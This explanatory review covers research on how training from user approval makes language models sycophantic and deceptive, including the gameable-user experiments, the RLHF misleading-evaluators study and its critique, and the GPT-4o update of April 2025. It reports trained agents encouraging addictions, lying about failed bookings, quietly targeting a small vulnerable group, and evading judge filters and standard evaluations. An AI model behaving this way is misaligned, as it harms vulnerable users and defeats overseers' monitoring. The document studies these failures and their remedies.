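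Because of the exponential, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose corrections always score 0.5, while 95% of agreeing replies score 0 and 5% score 4. Agreeing replies average only 0.2, yet at β = 1 their share rises from 30% to 49%. At β = 10, which keeps the policy much closer to the initial model, their share falls slightly. A developer who compares only average scores could therefore miss the increase in agreement at β = 1.

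Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, the reward models scored 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

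Shapira and colleagues offer a plausible conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, since someone with a mistaken belief tends to prefer the reply that shares it. John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper, has made a similar point, quoted in the newsletter Interconnects. Live users always judge replies to their own prompts, whereas paid annotators often judge replies to someone else's.

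The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty of β log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of agreeing replies whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. In the first example, the penalty is exactly one point, and agreement stays at 30%. The penalty makes the smallest change to the trained policy that stops agreement from increasing. However, a developer must know which beliefs are false and detect agreement reliably, and an agent could learn to endorse a belief in ways the detector misses.

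Not every study finds that preference training increases sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes part of this disagreement to how studies measure sycophancy. Many tests count how often a model changes its answer when a user disagrees. That rate depends both on how much the user's claim moves the model and on how firmly the model held its original answer, and later training mainly changes the second.

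### Four environments with gameable users

To test what an agent would do to win approval, Williams and colleagues built four environments with "gameable" users, meaning users whose positive feedback an agent can win through harmful behaviour.

| Environment | The user's situation | Why a bad reply can earn approval | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Has a strong urge to gamble, steal, drink or the like | The user likes support for the urge | To encourage the behaviour |
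| Booking assistance | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event | The user can't see that the booking tool failed | To lie about the booking or discourage it |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user enjoys it and rates later replies higher | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Reveals a political opinion | The user likes agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

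Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 conversation openings. The agent was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had safety training and behaved well in almost all the environments at the start. Another copy of the same model played most of the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini played the users in the action-advice environment because the smaller model was not realistic enough there.

Each round of training used the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples to update the agent with KTO. The next round used fresh conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicine from work. The trained agent called the plan clever and gave advice on hiding it.

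In booking assistance, the agent's call to the booking tool always failed, and users tended to give poor ratings when the agent admitted this. The agent learned to avoid admitting it by saying the booking had succeeded, questioning whether the user should go at all, or continuing to ask for details as if the call had not failed. A real customer would eventually discover that there was no ticket, so lying about the booking helps the agent's rating only if the customer gives it before then.

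Training Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also produced harmful behaviour. But in all these conversations the agent replied only once or twice. In exploratory runs with up to ten turns, training was too unstable to make the harm noticeably worse. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what an agent can learn from approval than about manipulation that it plans over a long conversation.

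### Harming 2% of users

Most people who seek help with an addiction don't want a chatbot to encourage it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Each user's profile described them as either independent or easily influenced by the therapist, and only the easily influenced users rewarded harmful replies. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the agent learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

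Such a small group could have so much influence partly because only the top sixteenth of conversations (6.25%) became positive training examples. If every gameable user gave a harmful reply a very high rating, their 2% of conversations could supply almost a third of those examples. Thumbs-up ratings are also rare in real use, so a small group of enthusiastic users may have an outsized influence on a live product.

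In further experiments, where half the users were gameable, the agent learned to target them even when no description such as "gullible" identified them. When the only clue was whether the profile suggested that the user liked red or blue, the agent learned to harm gameable users even faster. The word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful. When both groups began with identical messages, the agent had to tell them apart during the conversation and made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

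Targeting also makes the harm hard to find. If the targeted group makes up 2% of users, a developer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none from that group.

### Distorted reasoning and missed warnings

Williams and colleagues gave one trained therapy agent a hidden scratchpad in which to reason before replying, though it had not used one during training. The reasoning almost never led the agent to reject the harmful reply. It usually claimed that encouraging the behaviour was good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". They read examples of the reasoning but did not measure it systematically, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Still, the result suggests that a monitor could find a reassuring justification in a harmful agent's scratchpad.

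Standard evaluations often showed little or no change either, even for agents trained only with gameable users. The researchers used a test of toxic sentence completions and two tests of sycophancy, one with quiz questions and the other with requests for feedback on poems, arguments and mathematics. The agent that targeted 2% of users showed no difference at all. The tests contained nothing resembling a conversation with a vulnerable therapy user, so they didn't trigger the behaviour.

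### Two remedies that backfired

One attempted remedy was to mix safety data into every round of training, using two public collections of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. Even when this data made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour in therapy conversations fell only slightly. The mixed training did improve scores on the standard evaluations, so a developer could have wrongly concluded that it had worked.

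The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before each update. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every case.

In booking assistance, filtering stopped the agent from lying about successful bookings, but the agent then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning a trip to New York because of the weather. The judge had access to the failed tool calls, and its instructions classified hiding errors from users as deception. It still missed much of this behaviour, because advice about the weather can look helpful.

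In therapy talk and political questions, the judge caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the agent still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed. Even after the worst examples are removed, an agent may behave worse than the examples that remain. Developers should check the trained agent's behaviour on users like those in training, because Williams and colleagues found harmful behaviour there that the standard evaluations missed.

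### The objection that the result was built in

Williams and colleagues designed these environments to reward harmful behaviour. The booking tool always failed, and users who took harmful actions had a good experience. The researchers accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not estimate how often it does. The experiment with 2% of users matters most to this reply, because only a small minority has to reward harm. They also note that exposing real people to such an agent would raise ethical problems.

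The reply is convincing about what can happen, but how often it happens in practice remains unknown. The simulated users' approval was also the only reward, whereas companies usually combine several. It is also unclear in which direction simulation biases the result. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were far more sycophantic towards the model than real ones. But in real conversations the user's and the model's sycophancy reinforced each other, while in simulated ones the model became less sycophantic as the user became more so.

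### When the agent can't tell who wants validation

An agent can easily target people when it has their profiles, but many chatbots know little about their users. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* with RLVER, an existing method that rewards an agent for a simulated user's final emotional state. In RLVER's standard set of simulated users, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied this share from 0% to 50% and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO.

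The agents were tested on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this rate almost unchanged, and each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by three or four percentage points.

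Asking for honesty did not measurably reduce the rise in wrongful endorsement. In the runs with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, wrongful endorsement rose by 12.7 points for ordinary posts and by 11.1 points when posters asked the agent to tell them directly if they were wrong. Training had lowered the agents' standard for approving of anyone, so they also endorsed more of the posters who were not at fault. As a result, they remained at least as good at distinguishing these posters from those who were at fault.

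When the agent could read each user's goal during training, it behaved more like the agent in Williams and colleagues' experiment. It endorsed at least 96% of posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. Hiding information about users can therefore prevent targeting but spread a milder harm to all users. Scores on standard benchmarks again did not clearly change.

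Language models played all the users in training and judged the replies, although their judgements agreed closely with those of two human annotators. Other teams had also released models after similar empathy training, and five of the six usable ones were more likely than their starting models to endorse posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. Those models differ from their starting models in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't show that the mixture of users caused the increase.

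### Real evaluators who became easier to mislead

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on real people using two tasks with known answers and a 7-billion-parameter model for each. In one task, a Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model wrote a program.

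The researchers trained the models with PPO. For the passages, they used one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. The programming reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests, because human evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

They then hired 35 people, who had three minutes to check each answer against the passage, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes to test each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from before or after PPO. In the table, a false positive is a wrong output that an evaluator accepted as correct.

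| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, although the models became hardly any more accurate. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its wrong programs were harder to read but often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so their errors were not due to laziness.

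When the researchers rewarded the models for being correct in a control experiment, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. They also tried a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on these models.

### A dispute over the evidence

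In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and found that training had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models saw no passage. The model could therefore learn to sound right but rarely to answer correctly. The software also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task.

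They repeated the general-reward experiment with the full passages, a newer Llama model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of stagnating. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text explains most of the improvement. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model.

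The critics, one of whom, Micah Carroll, also co-led the study of gameable users, accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They dispute how strong the effect is in ordinary training. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues reply that many teams shorten texts to save computing power, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who lack time to check long documents.

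The critique greatly weakens the claim that standard training makes models misleading, at least for the passages. The rise in evaluators' errors is still evidence about the narrower case where neither the model nor the reward has access to the truth. A booking agent, however, can see that a tool has failed, and reporting the failure may be the easiest way to be correct. It will learn to report failures only if the reward reflects what happened in the database.

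### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case with real users involved ChatGPT, and OpenAI describes it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

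The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including fresher data and changes to memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable replies, so it probably made the sycophancy worse. The company gives no figures and did not report testing each change separately, so its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. The account is consistent with the biases that Meta's team found in similar signals.

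The new version did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, mostly because of its tone. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it, which it later called the wrong decision.

An A/B test is a poor check on sycophancy if it measures the same approval that training rewarded. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that choosing releases by A/B test can also select for models that keep people coming back, even if no reward explicitly targets retention. The Decoder, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success at OpenAI. The newspaper also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health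 crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases illustrate the possible harm, but they do not show that training on thumbs-up ratings caused the crises.

OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception and sycophancy as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give more weight to expert testers, and planned to let some volunteers try new versions early. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on measuring ChatGPT's long-term usefulness. OpenAI described these changes without reporting results that show how well they worked.

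### Feedback after the consequences

If people approve of bad replies because they can't foresee the results, one remedy is to ask for their feedback after they have seen the results. Liang and colleagues simulate the results so that training doesn't have to wait. In their main test, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The chatbot sees all the products' features, but the customer has to ask about them. After the customer decides, another language model simulates the outcome before a simulated customer gives feedback.

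The simulation must not rely on what the agent claimed. For a booking agent, the simulation would start from the reservation database, so a customer who had been given a false confirmation would arrive at the airport and find no ticket. Nothing the agent says to the customer can change that result. A simulator that is often wrong could still reward bad advice, but the agent couldn't cause the simulator's errors by persuading the customer.

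To measure real benefit, the researchers gave a score of −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8. In simulated conversations, training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction, but real benefit fell below zero. Training on feedback given after the outcome raised both.

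The researchers then tested two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 200 people. Participants received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, questioned the chatbot and decided whether to buy. They immediately rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and all participants gave a second rating on the same scale.

| Model trained on | Immediate rating | Later rating | Real benefit | Buyers who regretted the purchase |
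|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a thumbs-up button would not have shown which model served people better. This is good evidence for delayed feedback with real people, but a language model supplied all the training feedback. The human study also tested only models trained with offline DPO, although the simulated experiments included online PPO. Its participants chose from fixed questions, received prewritten replies and had a single requirement that was easy to check.

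Waiting for real outcomes would avoid the simulator's errors, but if a customer books a flight three months ahead, the feedback will arrive after the company has replaced the agent several times. A program can check some consequences without a simulation or a delay, for example by looking for the ticket in the database as soon as the agent announces a booking.

Later feedback may also miss the subtler behaviour that Williams and colleagues' filter produced. In Liang and colleagues' human study, people who bought nothing received no further information. Similarly, a customer whom an agent has talked out of a good trip may never learn what they missed, and could remain satisfied with the advice. A developer could check for this behaviour by comparing how often the agent discourages bookings after a tool error with how often it does so when the tool works.
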